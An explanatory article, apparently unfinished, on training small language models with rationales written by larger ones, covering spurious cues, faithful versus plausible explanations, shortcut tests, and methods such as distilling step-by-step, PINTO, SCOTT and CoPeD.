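# Training small models on explanations written by large language models: do they learn the right reasons, and what does filtering the explanations change?

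## What is a rationale, and when has a model learned the right reasons?

A rationale is a text that gives reasons for an answer. Large language models produce rationales easily, and researchers use them to train smaller models that cost less to run. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model, the student, learns from the outputs of a large one, the teacher. A student can learn from the teacher's answers alone. When researchers add rationales, they often also want the student to answer for the reasons a careful person would give, so that it keeps answering correctly when the data change.

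In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) built a training set for labelling social media posts as offensive or not offensive. They picked 500 real offensive posts that mention a username with "@" and 500 inoffensive ones that don't. A student model can label all 1,000 correctly by looking for the "@". Training changes a model only so far as the change reduces its errors, so once the model relies on the "@", training does little to teach it what an insult is. The model then flags a cheerful post telling @AnonymousCookie about a new Planet of the Apes film as offensive.

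The username is a shortcut, or spurious cue, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but does not make it right. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, point out that ordinary statistics cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real reason, since "@" predicts the label as well as any insult does. They use causation to distinguish them instead, because deleting the insult makes the post less offensive but deleting the username does not.

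A rationale adds a sentence to the training target for each post, which would otherwise be a one-word label. For example, one post in the collection declares that women shouldn't be sports announcers, and its human-written rationale reads "This post implies that women are not competent". A model can't produce that sentence just by detecting an "@". It has to pick up what the post is about, and the hope is that the same information will then decide the label. But the training procedure doesn't guarantee this, because a self-rationalizing model (one trained to output a rationale together with its answer) could write the rationale from the content of the post and still take the label from the "@".

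Teachers also make mistakes, so many projects put a verifier between teacher and student. A verifier is a model or program that scores a rationale or its answer, and a filter is the rule that keeps only the rationales the verifier accepts. The simplest filter is the answer check, which keeps a rationale if its final answer matches the known one. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) describes the use of this filter, on the grounds that a wrong final answer probably means a fault somewhere in the reasoning. But a correct answer can still come with faulty reasoning. For example, a teacher might correctly call the post about sports announcers offensive, but "because it singles out another user by name". The answer check would keep this rationale because its answer is right, even though its reason is the shortcut.

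### Natural language inference and e-SNLI

Many experiments on rationales use natural language inference (NLI). In this task, the model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If a man leans over a pickup truck, it follows that he is touching a truck. If a woman stands behind a child on a swing, they may or may not be a mother playing with her daughter, so that pair is neutral.

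The standard collection of such pairs is the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), which has about 570,000. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) added human explanations to it. Its 6,325 crowd workers saw the two sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words they thought essential, and wrote an explanation that had to reuse at least half of those words. For the pair about the swing, a worker wrote, "Child does not imply daughter and woman does not imply mother."

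Highlights and free-text sentences are different kinds of rationale. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, gives an example in which the premise has a race dog running on a track and the hypothesis puts it in its yard. A highlight can only mark words already in the input, such as "track" and "yard", while a free-text rationale can add the fact that connects them, that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. Language models write free text, and "rationale" on its own usually means a short text of this kind. A long step-by-step rationale is called a chain of thought.

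e-SNLI is a human product with human flaws. The team graded a sample of 1,000 explanations and put the error rate at 9.62%, rising to nearly 20% for entailment pairs, where workers tended to mention one reason out of several or just repeat the hypothesis. They also found workers filling in templates, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", and had 11% of the dataset explained again.

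That template is an example of label leakage, in which a rationale's wording reveals the answer without giving a reason for it. Anyone who reads "just because … doesn't mean" knows the label is neutral, whatever the two sentences are about. A classifier that Camburu and colleagues trained to guess the label from the explanation alone was right 96.83% of the time, but that figure doesn't measure leakage alone, because a good reason also lets a reader work out the answer. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a measure that tries to separate leakage from good reasons. Teachers also leak the label when they write a rationale after seeing the correct answer. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales* reports phrases like "supports the given label" in roughly 50 of 10,000 samples. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) uses a related term, answer leakage, more narrowly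 for the earliest point in a chain of thought at which the correct answer appears outright.

### Plausible and faithful rationales

The model that flags usernames might write "This post is offensive because it mentions a username." Nobody would accept that as a reason, but it accurately describes what the model did. The same model might instead write "This post implies that women are not competent", even though it based the label on the "@". That explanation is convincing but has nothing to do with how the model chose the label.

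Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use the usual terms for these two qualities: a rationale is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the model's answer. The first sentence above is faithful but implausible, and the second is plausible but unfaithful.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, reproduce a real example of the second kind. A language model had to judge whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence, with "implausible" as option A and "plausible" as option B. It chose B, explaining that throw-ins are common in football. When the options were swapped, it chose B again, which now meant "implausible", and explained that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throw-ins. The order of the options apparently had a strong influence on the answer,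 but neither explanation mentions it.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings of rationales can only measure plausibility, not faithfulness, because a person who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. They add that training a system on human-written explanations pushes it to produce plausible explanations but does not guarantee faithful ones. The same is true of a student model trained on rationales. Ludan and colleagues use human explanations only as an extra training signal and do not claim that they describe how any model works internally.

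So even well-written rationales don't show how a student model got its answers. We have to judge that from its answers on inputs where the shortcut and the right reason lead to different answers.

### Why ordinary test accuracy is not enough

Researchers usually split one collection at random into training and test sets, so any shortcut that works on the training set also works on the test set. If the test posts came from the same lopsided collection as the training posts, the "@" detector would score 100%.

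The best-known real example comes from NLI. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on SNLI hypotheses without the premises, even though the correct label depends on how the two relate. The classifier got 67% right, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. It could do this because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had habits. To contradict a premise, they often added "not" or "nobody", or wrote that people were sleeping. To write something that followed from the premise, they often replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors".

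Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove this problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on NLI data written by LLMs. Classifiers trained on one LLM's data transferred better to other LLMs' data than to SNLI, which suggests that data from different LLMs contains similar patterns.

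A model relies on the right reasons, in the sense that experiments can check, if its answers stay correct when the shortcuts stop working. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tests self-rationalizing models this way. There are three common ways to make a shortcut stop working.

### Challenge sets

One way to check is to write new test items on which a known shortcut fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that NLI models were answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset drawn from many genres, 2,158 training pairs support that rule and 261 contradict it. Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 pairs made from templates, half of which break this rule or one of two narrower versions of it. For example,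 "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not entail it. Four models, including BERT, then the state of the art, did well on the ordinary MultiNLI test but mostly scored under 10% on the pairs where the rule fails, when guessing would have given 50%.

Kaushik and colleagues had people edit existing pairs instead, changing as little as possible while making a different label correct. For example, the premise "An elderly woman in a crowd pushing a wheelchair" entails the hypothesis that there is an elderly woman in a crowd. If "woman" in the premise is changed to "person", the hypothesis no longer follows. The hypothesis is the same in both pairs, so a model that reads only the hypothesis must get one of them wrong. BERT, trained on all of SNLI, scored 90.4% on original pairs and 54.3% on pairs with edited premises.

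Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, extended the idea to ten datasets, with a strict score that counts a group of edited items only if the model gets every one right. They acknowledge that such tests can show that a model has gone wrong but can't confirm that it is right, because nobody can write out every variation. A model that passes HANS, for example, has given up the word-overlap rule, or at least doesn't apply it to sentences like these, but it may use other rules of that kind.

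### The hard part of an ordinary test set

New items look different from the training data. HANS, for example, has many sentences about judges, actors and lawyers, and a model might get them wrong because the style is unfamiliar. The alternative is to keep the ordinary test set and separately examine the items where shortcuts lead to the wrong answer.

Gururangan and colleagues called an item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier labeled it correctly and hard if it didn't. The best of the three NLI models they tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Ross and colleagues also made their own split by searching the training data for features that go with a label more often than chance would explain. For example, "sleeping" goes with contradiction, and heavy word overlap goes with entailment. A test item is hard if its features all go with wrong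 labels, easy if they all go with the right one, and left out if they conflict. Few items met either condition, and the NLI test yielded 333 hard ones and 76 easy ones.

Hard items may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so a low score on them does not by itself show that a model uses shortcuts. Comparing two models on the same items, one trained with rationales and one without, is more informative. Ross and colleagues make this comparison and also track the gap between accuracy on easy and hard items, reading a smaller gap as less reliance on shortcuts.

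### Planted shortcuts

The username experiment belongs to the remaining type, in which the experimenter puts the shortcut into the training data and leaves it out of the test data. This gives the most control because the experimenter knows what the shortcut is and how strong it is. Ludan and colleagues planted several shortcuts, including the length of the input and the tense of its first verb. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) uses the same design.

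Two numbers summarise the outcome. For the accuracy drop, the experimenter trains one model on ordinary data and another on the skewed data, runs both on the same ordinary test, and subtracts the first accuracy from the second. The prediction-cue correlation measures how closely the second model's answers follow the cue. Here are invented counts for a test of 200 posts, 50 of each kind:

| Kind of post | Called offensive after ordinary training | Called offensive after skewed training |
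|---|---|---|
| Offensive, username | 40 | 48 |
| Not offensive, username | 10 | 42 |
| Offensive, no username | 40 | 8 |
| Not offensive, no username | 10 | 2 |

The first model gets 160 posts right, or 80%. The second gets 48 + 8 + 8 + 48 = 112 right, or 56%, so the accuracy drop is −24 points. For the correlation, ignore the true labels and count predictions. Of the 100 posts with a username, the second model calls a = 90 offensive and b = 10 not offensive; of the 100 without, it calls c = 10 offensive and d = 90 not. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

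(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)) = (8,100 − 100) / 10,000 = 0.8.

A value of 1 means the model's answers follow the cue perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. The value is 0 for the first model, which calls 50 posts offensive in each group. In the real username experiment, the value was 0.991 for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, when it was trained on labels alone. Adding rationales lowered the value only to 0.915, although rationales helped much more against most other cues.

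Either number can mislead on its own. Accuracy may fall because the skewed training set is a poor sample in some other way, and the correlation shows whether the cue caused the drop. A small drop may only mean that accuracy was already low. On e-SNLI, BART, a far smaller model than GPT-3, dropped just 2.1 points on average when trained with rationales, compared with 30.6 without them. But with rationales it had started at 46.2%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on this two-way task.

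This control makes the experiments less realistic. In Ludan and colleagues' main experiments, the cue matches the label in every training example. They note that shortcuts in real data may be weaker and that several may occur together.

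## How does a large model's explanation train a smaller model?

In nearly every project that trains a student on a teacher's rationales, researchers prompt the teacher, collect its rationales, arrange them into a training format, train the student and put it to use. The training format matters most here, because in two common formats the student's answer cannot depend on the rationale it writes.

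### From the prompt to the finished student

The prompt usually contains a few worked examples. In *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023) gave the teacher about ten, each with a question, a rationale and an answer, followed by a new question for the teacher to answer in the same format. In one of their problems, Jesse has 16 square feet of carpet, and the task is to find how much more she needs for a room 11 feet long and 15 feet wide. The rationale includes the rule that area is length times width and uses it to reach the answer, (11 × 15) − 16 = 149. A student trained only on the answer "149" would need many similar problems to learn the rule.

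This teacher was answer-blind, so it wrote its rationales without seeing the correct answers. An answer-conditioned teacher is given the correct answer and has to justify it, which produces a rationale even for questions the teacher would have got wrong. However, *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that answer-conditioning lowered the student's score on a mathematics test by 16.2 points, compared with an otherwise identical answer-blind pipeline.

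Researchers can collect one rationale per question or many. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023) trained students of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and found it essential to sample many chains of thought for each question. Most projects then filter the rationales, usually with the answer check.

The student is normally a small language model that already has general training. Researchers fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on the new examples. The student reads a question q and has to predict the target text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

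L = −Σ log P(tᵢ | q, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where tᵢ is the i-th token of the target. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The older kind of distillation also copies the probabilities the teacher assigned to every alternative token. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) gives two reasons why this is rare with chains of thought: proprietary teachers often don't reveal their probabilities, and models from different families split text into different tokens. So the student usually learns from the teacher's text alone.

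The steps have stayed the same since 2023, but the rationales have become much longer. According to *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026), the main approach is now to train students on long chains of thought from reasoning models such as DeepSeek's R1. The same paper cites evidence that small students learn better from short solutions, and that training on even a few long ones can make them much worse.

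### Which training formats let the rationale affect the answer?

| Format | What the student writes | What it has read when it answers | Can the answer depend on the written rationale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale first | Rationale, then answer | Question and its own rationale | Yes, but it need not |
| Answer first | Answer, then rationale | Question | No |
| Two tasks | Answer to one request, rationale to another | Question | No |
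| Rationale as input | Answer only | Question and another model's rationale | Yes, but it need not |

A language model writes from left to right, and each token depends only on the text before it. An answer-first student writes its answer before its rationale, so the rationale cannot affect that answer. A two-task student writes its answer and its rationale in separate runs, and neither run has access to the other's output, so the rationale cannot affect the answer there either. Training on rationales can still improve the answers in both formats, because the same weights produce the answers and the rationales. What the student learned about areas in order to write about Jesse's carpet may also help it get 149.

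These formats are practical because the student doesn't need to write a rationale once it is in use. They can also improve accuracy. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, trained three small students on three question-answering datasets, and putting the answer before the rationale gave higher accuracy than putting it after in all nine combinations. On CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-2 scored 63.1% when trained on answers alone, 67.2% with the rationale first and 70.9% with the answer first. They hypothesize that rationale-first students have a harder task because they must produce a coherent text before they can answer.

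Shuffling the words of the training rationales cut GPT-2's score to 34.6% in the rationale-first format but left it at 69.6% in the answer-first format. This would be expected if only the rationale-first student's answer depends on the text it has just written, a dependence that lowered its score here.

Students trained on today's long chains of thought seem to rely heavily on the chains they write. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) compared the answers that models favoured before and after writing a chain of thought. Students distilled from reasoning models changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for full-size reasoning models. Many of the changes corrected a mistake. The distilled students also started out less certain, so they had more to gain from the chain. These changes are good evidence that the chain affects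 the answer, though it can still contain the wrong reasons.

### Distilling step-by-step

The two-task format became well known through Hsieh and colleagues, whose method is still a common baseline. The student sees each question twice, once with a prefix that asks for the answer and once with a prefix that asks for the rationale. The total loss is

L = L_label + λ · L_rationale.

L_label is the average loss on the answers, L_rationale is the average loss on the rationales, and λ is the weight given to the rationale loss. If λ is 0, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The answers can be human labels or, for unlabelled data, the teacher's predictions.

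The teacher was PaLM, a Google model from 2022 with 540 billion parameters. The students were T5 models (an older Google family) with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. Two of the four benchmarks were NLI datasets: e-SNLI, and ANLI, whose pairs people wrote to fool existing models. The others were CommonsenseQA and SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems. These are the accuracies, in percent, for the smallest student on the full datasets with human labels:

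| Training | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 88.38 | 43.58 | 62.19 | 62.63 |
| Rationale first, in one sequence | 88.88 | 43.50 | 61.37 | 63.00 |
| Two tasks | 89.51 | 49.58 | 63.29 | 65.50 |

Two-task training raised scores by 6 points on ANLI and about 1 point on e-SNLI and CommonsenseQA. Rationale-first training made little difference and was slightly worse than training without rationales on two of the datasets. When the team replaced PaLM with GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, the two-task student still improved, but by less; it scored 48.15% on ANLI, for example.

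With rationales, the 220-million-parameter student needed only 12.5% of e-SNLI to beat the same student trained on the full dataset without them. It needed 25% of ANLI, 75% of CommonsenseQA and 80% of SVAMP to do the same. Some students also outperformed their teacher. For example, a 770-million-parameter T5 trained on 80% of ANLI beat PaLM, which had seen only the few examples in its prompt.

These results don't show whether the students answered for the right reasons, because the tests were ordinary ones on which shortcuts keep working. The students' need for less data doesn't show this either, since a rationale might help a student find the right feature or a shortcut sooner, and accuracy would rise in both cases. The ANLI result is the most suggestive, because shortcuts should work less well on pairs written to fool models, but its training and test pairs still came from the same process.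 Inspecting the student's rationales doesn't help in the two-task format, because they have no effect on its answers.

In a recent study of medical questions, training on a larger model's explanations made a small model's answers more accurate but its written reasoning worse. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B, a student with 8 billion parameters, on chains of thought from DeepSeek-V3.2. The student's accuracy, measured by taking the most frequent of 64 sampled answers to each question, rose from 74.7% to 84.4%. Another language model checked individual steps of the chains for factual errors. Of the steps it could judge, it marked 30.6% as wrong before training and 50.3% after, compared with 17.3% for the teacher. A clinical expert who checked 150 steps without knowing which model wrote them ranked the three in the same order, with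 27.4% of steps wrong before training, 40.7% after and 2.4% for the teacher.

Jiang and colleagues traced much of the gain in accuracy to questions where the correct option was already the untrained student's second most frequent answer. Training mostly made the student favor correct answers that it was already giving some of the time. The false steps don't prove that the student used a shortcut, because a false step may have had no effect on which answer it chose. But anyone who judged this student by accuracy alone would have assumed that its medical reasoning had improved too.

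### Students that ignore their own rationales

A student model that writes its rationale before its answer can base the answer on the rationale, but nothing forces it to. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a student trained in the standard way. Given a description of a desk with a fuchsia dog leash and a teal necklace, the student had to say whether the leash was turquoise. It wrote that the leash was fuchsia but then answered yes.

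A student that writes the rationale before the answer has a loss of −log P(a | q, r) on the answer tokens, where q is the question, r the rationale and a the answer. If something in the question already predicts the answer, the student can bring this loss close to zero without using r. Ordinary training data gives each question only one correct answer, so the student never sees the same question with a rationale that leads to a different answer.

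Researchers have two main ways to measure whether a student's answer is consistent with its rationale. One is LAS, the leakage-adjusted score from Hase and colleagues. A separate model, the simulator, tries to predict the student's answer from the question alone and then from the question and the rationale, and the score is based on how much the rationale helps. The other way is to damage or replace the rationale and count how often the student's answer changes.

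LAS can show that a student's rationales and answers are associated, but not that the answers depend on the rationales. *PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reports a LAS of 6.86 on CommonsenseQA and 18.48 on QASC, an eight-choice science test, for a student that answers before it writes a rationale. Those answers can't have depended on the rationales. The student presumably wrote rationales to fit its answers, and that was enough to help the simulator predict them. Interventions are therefore better evidence of dependence.

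### PINTO: a penalty for unwarranted confidence

PINTO uses the format in which the rationale is an input. GPT-NeoX writes the rationales. It is frozen, meaning its weights never change, so it can't pick up shortcuts from the training set. The reasoner, a small T5 with 220 million parameters, reads the rationales and chooses an answer.

The writer produces one rationale for every answer choice, without being told which choice is correct. If the question is what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, it writes one rationale for "blotter", another for "inkwell", and so on. If it wrote only one rationale, it would in effect pick the answer, and the reasoner would only have to copy it. The design assumes that true facts supporting a wrong choice are hard to find, so the reasoner can tell the good rationale from the bad ones.

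For each choice aᵢ, the reasoner computes a score ρᵢ, which is the average log-probability of the choice's tokens given the question, the list of choices A and the rationale rᵢ. It turns the scores into probabilities with P(aᵢ) = exp(ρᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ρⱼ). Writing R for the full set of rationales and a* for the correct answer, the ordinary loss is

L_std = −log P(a* | q, A, R).

For the second loss, the program damages the rationales to get R′. Half the time it hides them from the reasoner completely, which imitates a reasoner that ignores them. Otherwise it replaces 30% of their tokens with random ones, which imitates a reasoner that misreads them. The loss is then

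L_reg = −Σᵢ Q′(aᵢ) log P(aᵢ | q, A, R′), with Q′ = (1 − ε)Q + εU.

Q puts all the probability on the correct answer, U spreads it evenly over the choices, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. With five choices and ε = 0.5, the target Q′ gives 0.6 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each of the others. When the rationale is damaged, a reasoner that matches this target has a loss of 1.23, while one that gives the correct answer 99% and splits the rest evenly has a loss of about 2.40. Training adds the loss on damaged rationales to the loss on intact ones, so the reasoner does best if it is confident with intact rationales and less confident with damaged ones.

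Wang and colleagues compared it with other student models of the same size. Accuracies are in percent. StrategyQA has yes/no questions with unstated intermediate steps, and OpenBookQA has four-choice science questions.

| Training | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenBookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 58.68 | 58.12 | 55.85 | 35.58 |
| Distilled, rationale first | 51.97 | 50.20 | 48.90 | 33.34 |
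| Distilled, answer first | 55.77 | 54.61 | 50.25 | 34.53 |
| PINTO without the penalty | 59.48 | 57.11 | 56.65 | 37.50 |
| PINTO | 61.67 | 60.87 | 58.85 | 37.82 |

The penalty also raised LAS on all four datasets, for example from 18.75 to 24.22 on CommonsenseQA. When trained on one dataset and tested on another, PINTO beat the answers-only student in all five pairings, by between 0.9 and 3.1 points. The rationale-first student did worse than the answers-only student in all five. PINTO's gains are mild evidence that it relies less on shortcuts, because a shortcut that works on one dataset may fail on another.

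PINTO's results were weaker on the intervention test, in which Wang and colleagues gave the reasoner rationales that the writer had produced for a different, randomly chosen question. Accuracy fell by only 2.62 points on CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.88 without the penalty, and by 1.55 points on OpenBookQA, compared with 0.35. With irrelevant rationales, the PINTO reasoner still got about 59% of CommonsenseQA right, roughly the same as a student that has never seen a rationale. It evidently relied on the question instead. The target Q′ allows this because it still gives the correct answer the highest probability when the rationale is unreadable, so the penalty lowers the reasoner's confidence without training it to choose a different answer.

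PINTO also takes a lot of compute to run, because GPT-NeoX has to write a rationale for every answer choice in every new question. Hsieh and colleagues object that this defeats much of the purpose of training a small model.

### SCOTT: one question, two rationales, two answers

*SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) doesn't need the large model after training. It uses the rationale-first format because the rationale has no influence on the decision in the answer-first and two-task formats. It changes both how the teacher writes rationales and how the student is trained.

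Researchers read 100 rationales from GPT-3 and judged that 42% added nothing to the question and 37% didn't justify the answer. For instance, when asked why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone, GPT-3 wrote that a Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes. A small model trained on such rationales learns that the rationale and the answer are only weakly related.

Their remedy is a form of contrastive decoding. The teacher, again GPT-NeoX, is answer-conditioned. At each step the program computes the probability of every possible next token twice, once with the correct answer a* in the prompt and once with a′, which is either a wrong answer or no answer. The growth of a token t is

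G(t) = log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)],

where both probabilities also depend on the prompt, the question and the text so far. The program picks the token with the highest value of log P(t | a*) + G(t), which is the same as the highest P(t | a*)² / P(t | a′).

One example question is whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries, and the answer is no. Ordinary decoding, which always takes the most likely token, produced a text that begins "The back is a part of the body" and later states that the back is not a fruit. Contrastive decoding against an empty answer produced one that begins "Manual labor can cause back pain." Suppose, with invented numbers, that "The" has a probability of 0.30 whether or not the teacher is given the answer, while "Manual" has 0.20 with the answer and 0.05 without it. Ordinary decoding picks "The". The contrastive values are 0.30² / 0.30 = 0.3 for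 "The" and 0.20² / 0.05 = 0.8 for "Manual", so contrastive decoding picks "Manual".

On 100 StrategyQA questions, annotators judged that 48% of the ordinary rationales supported the answer, compared with 63% of those decoded against a wrong answer. This decoding method needs the teacher's token probabilities, so it can't be used with many proprietary teachers.

The student's training adds a counterfactual loss. The teacher gets a wrong answer a′ as if it were correct and writes a rationale r′ for it. The student then has to give that wrong answer:

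L_counterfactual = −Σ log P(tᵢ | q, r′, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens of a′ only.

Because the sum leaves out the tokens of r′, the student doesn't learn to write false rationales. It only learns what to answer after reading one. This loss is added to the ordinary loss on true rationales and correct answers, and a keyword at the start of each example marks it as factual or counterfactual. Here is Wang and colleagues' own example, slightly condensed:

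| | Factual example | Counterfactual example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat? | Do black-tailed jackrabbits fear the European wildcat? |
| Rationale | The wildcat does not prey on the jackrabbit, so the jackrabbit does not fear it. | The wildcat preys on the jackrabbit, so it is a threat to the jackrabbit. |
| Answer | No | Yes |
| Tokens that count in the loss | Rationale and answer | Answer only |

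A student that answers from the question alone and gives "no" a probability of 0.95 in both cases has an answer loss of 0.05 on the factual example and 3.00 on the counterfactual one, or 3.05 in total. If it gives each answer a probability of 0.5, the total is 1.39. With both examples in training, the student gets the lowest loss by following the rationale, since giving 0.95 to "no" in the first case and to "yes" in the second brings the total down to 0.10.

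However, a student could get both examples of a yes/no question right without reading the rationale. The wrong answer is always the opposite one, so the student could simply reverse its answer whenever it sees the counterfactual keyword. This shortcut works much less well for questions with five choices, because the program picks the wrong answer at random.

Wang and colleagues tested dependence by replacing half the tokens in the student's own rationales at random. The students were T5 models with 3 billion parameters, and CREAK is a set of statements to mark true or false. The drops are in percentage points:

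| Training rationales | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Drop | CREAK accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 75.7 | 1.1 | 81.4 | 2.5 |
| Teacher, ordinary decoding | 75.2 | 12.3 | 79.9 | 7.7 |
| Teacher, ordinary decoding, plus counterfactual loss | 75.0 | 54.4 | 79.7 | 11.2 |
| Teacher, contrastive decoding | 75.3 | 21.3 | 80.2 | 9.9 |
| Teacher, contrastive decoding, plus counterfactual loss | 75.4 | 61.0 | 78.5 | 17.4 |

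The contrastive rows give results for decoding against a wrong answer. On CommonsenseQA, damaging the rationales lowers the full method's accuracy to about 14%, below the 20% expected from guessing. The counterfactual loss accounts for most of this drop, which is far larger than PINTO's, even allowing for the harsher damage. The student trained on human rationales did just as well with intact rationales, and damaging them barely lowered its accuracy, so its answers must have come mainly from the question. On CREAK, the full method still got about 61% right with damaged rationales, where guessing would give 50%. The loophole may be part of the reason, though accuracy also has less room to fall on a two-way task.

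The full method also raised LAS compared with ordinary decoding, from 10.6 to 17.9 on CommonsenseQA and from 19.4 to 29.4 on StrategyQA. Accuracy stayed roughly level, though it fell 1.5 points on QASC. Wang and colleagues found that larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS, probably because they can answer better without the rationale.

A student that follows its rationale may still rely on a shortcut, because the shortcut can influence what the rationale says. For example, a model that labels posts could respond to an "@" by writing that the post insults someone, then conclude from this that the post is offensive. Damaging the rationale would change the model's answer, so the model would pass the test. Neither loss in SCOTT discourages this, and the paper doesn't test its students on data where a known shortcut stops working.

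### CoPeD: revising wrong rationales and weighting good ones

CoPeD, the method of Xie and colleagues, starts from a set of correct and erroneous rationales for each question. The teacher is GPT-3.5, and a rationale counts as correct if its final answer is. The student has two tasks. For a correct rationale r⁺, it reads the question and writes the rationale, a short statement that the rationale is right, and the answer. For an erroneous rationale r⁻, it reads the question, the rationale and a statement that the rationale is wrong, and has to write r⁺. The total loss is

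L = (1 − α) · L_answer + α · L_correction,

and α = 0.5 worked best. SCOTT teaches the student to follow a wrong rationale to a wrong answer, whereas CoPeD teaches it to repair the rationale and never to answer from a bad one.

Since a correct answer doesn't guarantee a good rationale, CoPeD also weights the examples in the answer task. For example i, let Lᵣ be the student's loss on the rationale and Lₐ its loss on the answer. The weight is

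wᵢ ∝ exp(−(Lᵣ + Lₐ + |Lᵣ − Lₐ|) / τ),

scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A high Lᵣ suggests a noisy rationale, a high Lₐ suggests that the rationale doesn't lead to the answer, and the last term penalises a mismatch between the two. The formula is simpler than it looks, because the three terms always add up to twice the larger loss. Take one example with losses of 1.0 and 0.5, and another with losses of 1.0 and 3.0. With τ = 5, the value used for most of the students, their weights are proportional to exp(−2/5) and exp(−6/5), or 69% and 31%.

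Xie and colleagues describe this as favouring rationales that support the answer, but Lₐ can also be low because the question contains a shortcut. The student will then predict the answer easily whatever the rationale contains, and the example will get a high weight. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it doesn't compare the student's loss with and without the rationale.

CoPeD raised accuracy when the student was LLaMA2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion parameters. On held-out questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, the student scored 69.8% with CoPeD and 58.5% with standard rationale-first training. The task setting alone gave 63.1%, and the weighting alone gave 60.9%. CoPeD also did better on all four benchmarks that the student hadn't trained on, by 5 to 10 points. With Mistral-7B as the student, CoPeD averaged 61.2% over the five benchmarks, slightly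 below the 61.6% of CasCoD, an earlier method that trains the student on the rationale and the answer in two successive steps.

In the same comparison, SCOTT averaged 31.6% on LLaMA2-7B, while standard training reached 44.3%. SCOTT had found that dependence on the rationale reduced accuracy only a little, but it used a different teacher, student and tasks, so the size of the reduction probably varies with the setting.

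Xie and colleagues used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to judge whether each answer could be derived from its rationale. Averaged across the two judges, it could for 81.2% of CoPeD's outputs and 74.2% of the standard student's. With the correct answer in place of the student's own, the figures were 70.2% and 59.3%. Xie and colleagues call the first measure faithfulness, but it only tests whether the rationale and answer agree. Without an experiment that damages the rationales, we don't know how much CoPeD's answers depend on them.

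The student didn't learn to recognise its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues let it judge its rationales and revise those it considered wrong, and accuracy hardly changed. When they had it revise only the rationales behind answers already known to be wrong, 15% to 30% of those answers became correct. This second test favours revision, because no correct answer can become wrong, and on multiple-choice questions even a random change will sometimes be correct.

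## Does training on explanations make a model rely less on shortcuts?

Training on explanations sometimes makes a model rely less on shortcuts, depending on the shortcut, the model and the amount of training data. Two research teams trained the same models with and without human-written explanations, then tested them on examples where the shortcut fails. Ross and colleagues studied shortcuts that already exist in ordinary datasets. Explanations sometimes helped when training data was scarce and tended to hurt when it was plentiful. Ludan and colleagues planted shortcuts that matched the label in every training example, and explanations prevented most of the resulting drop in accuracy in their largest model.

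### Shortcuts already in the data

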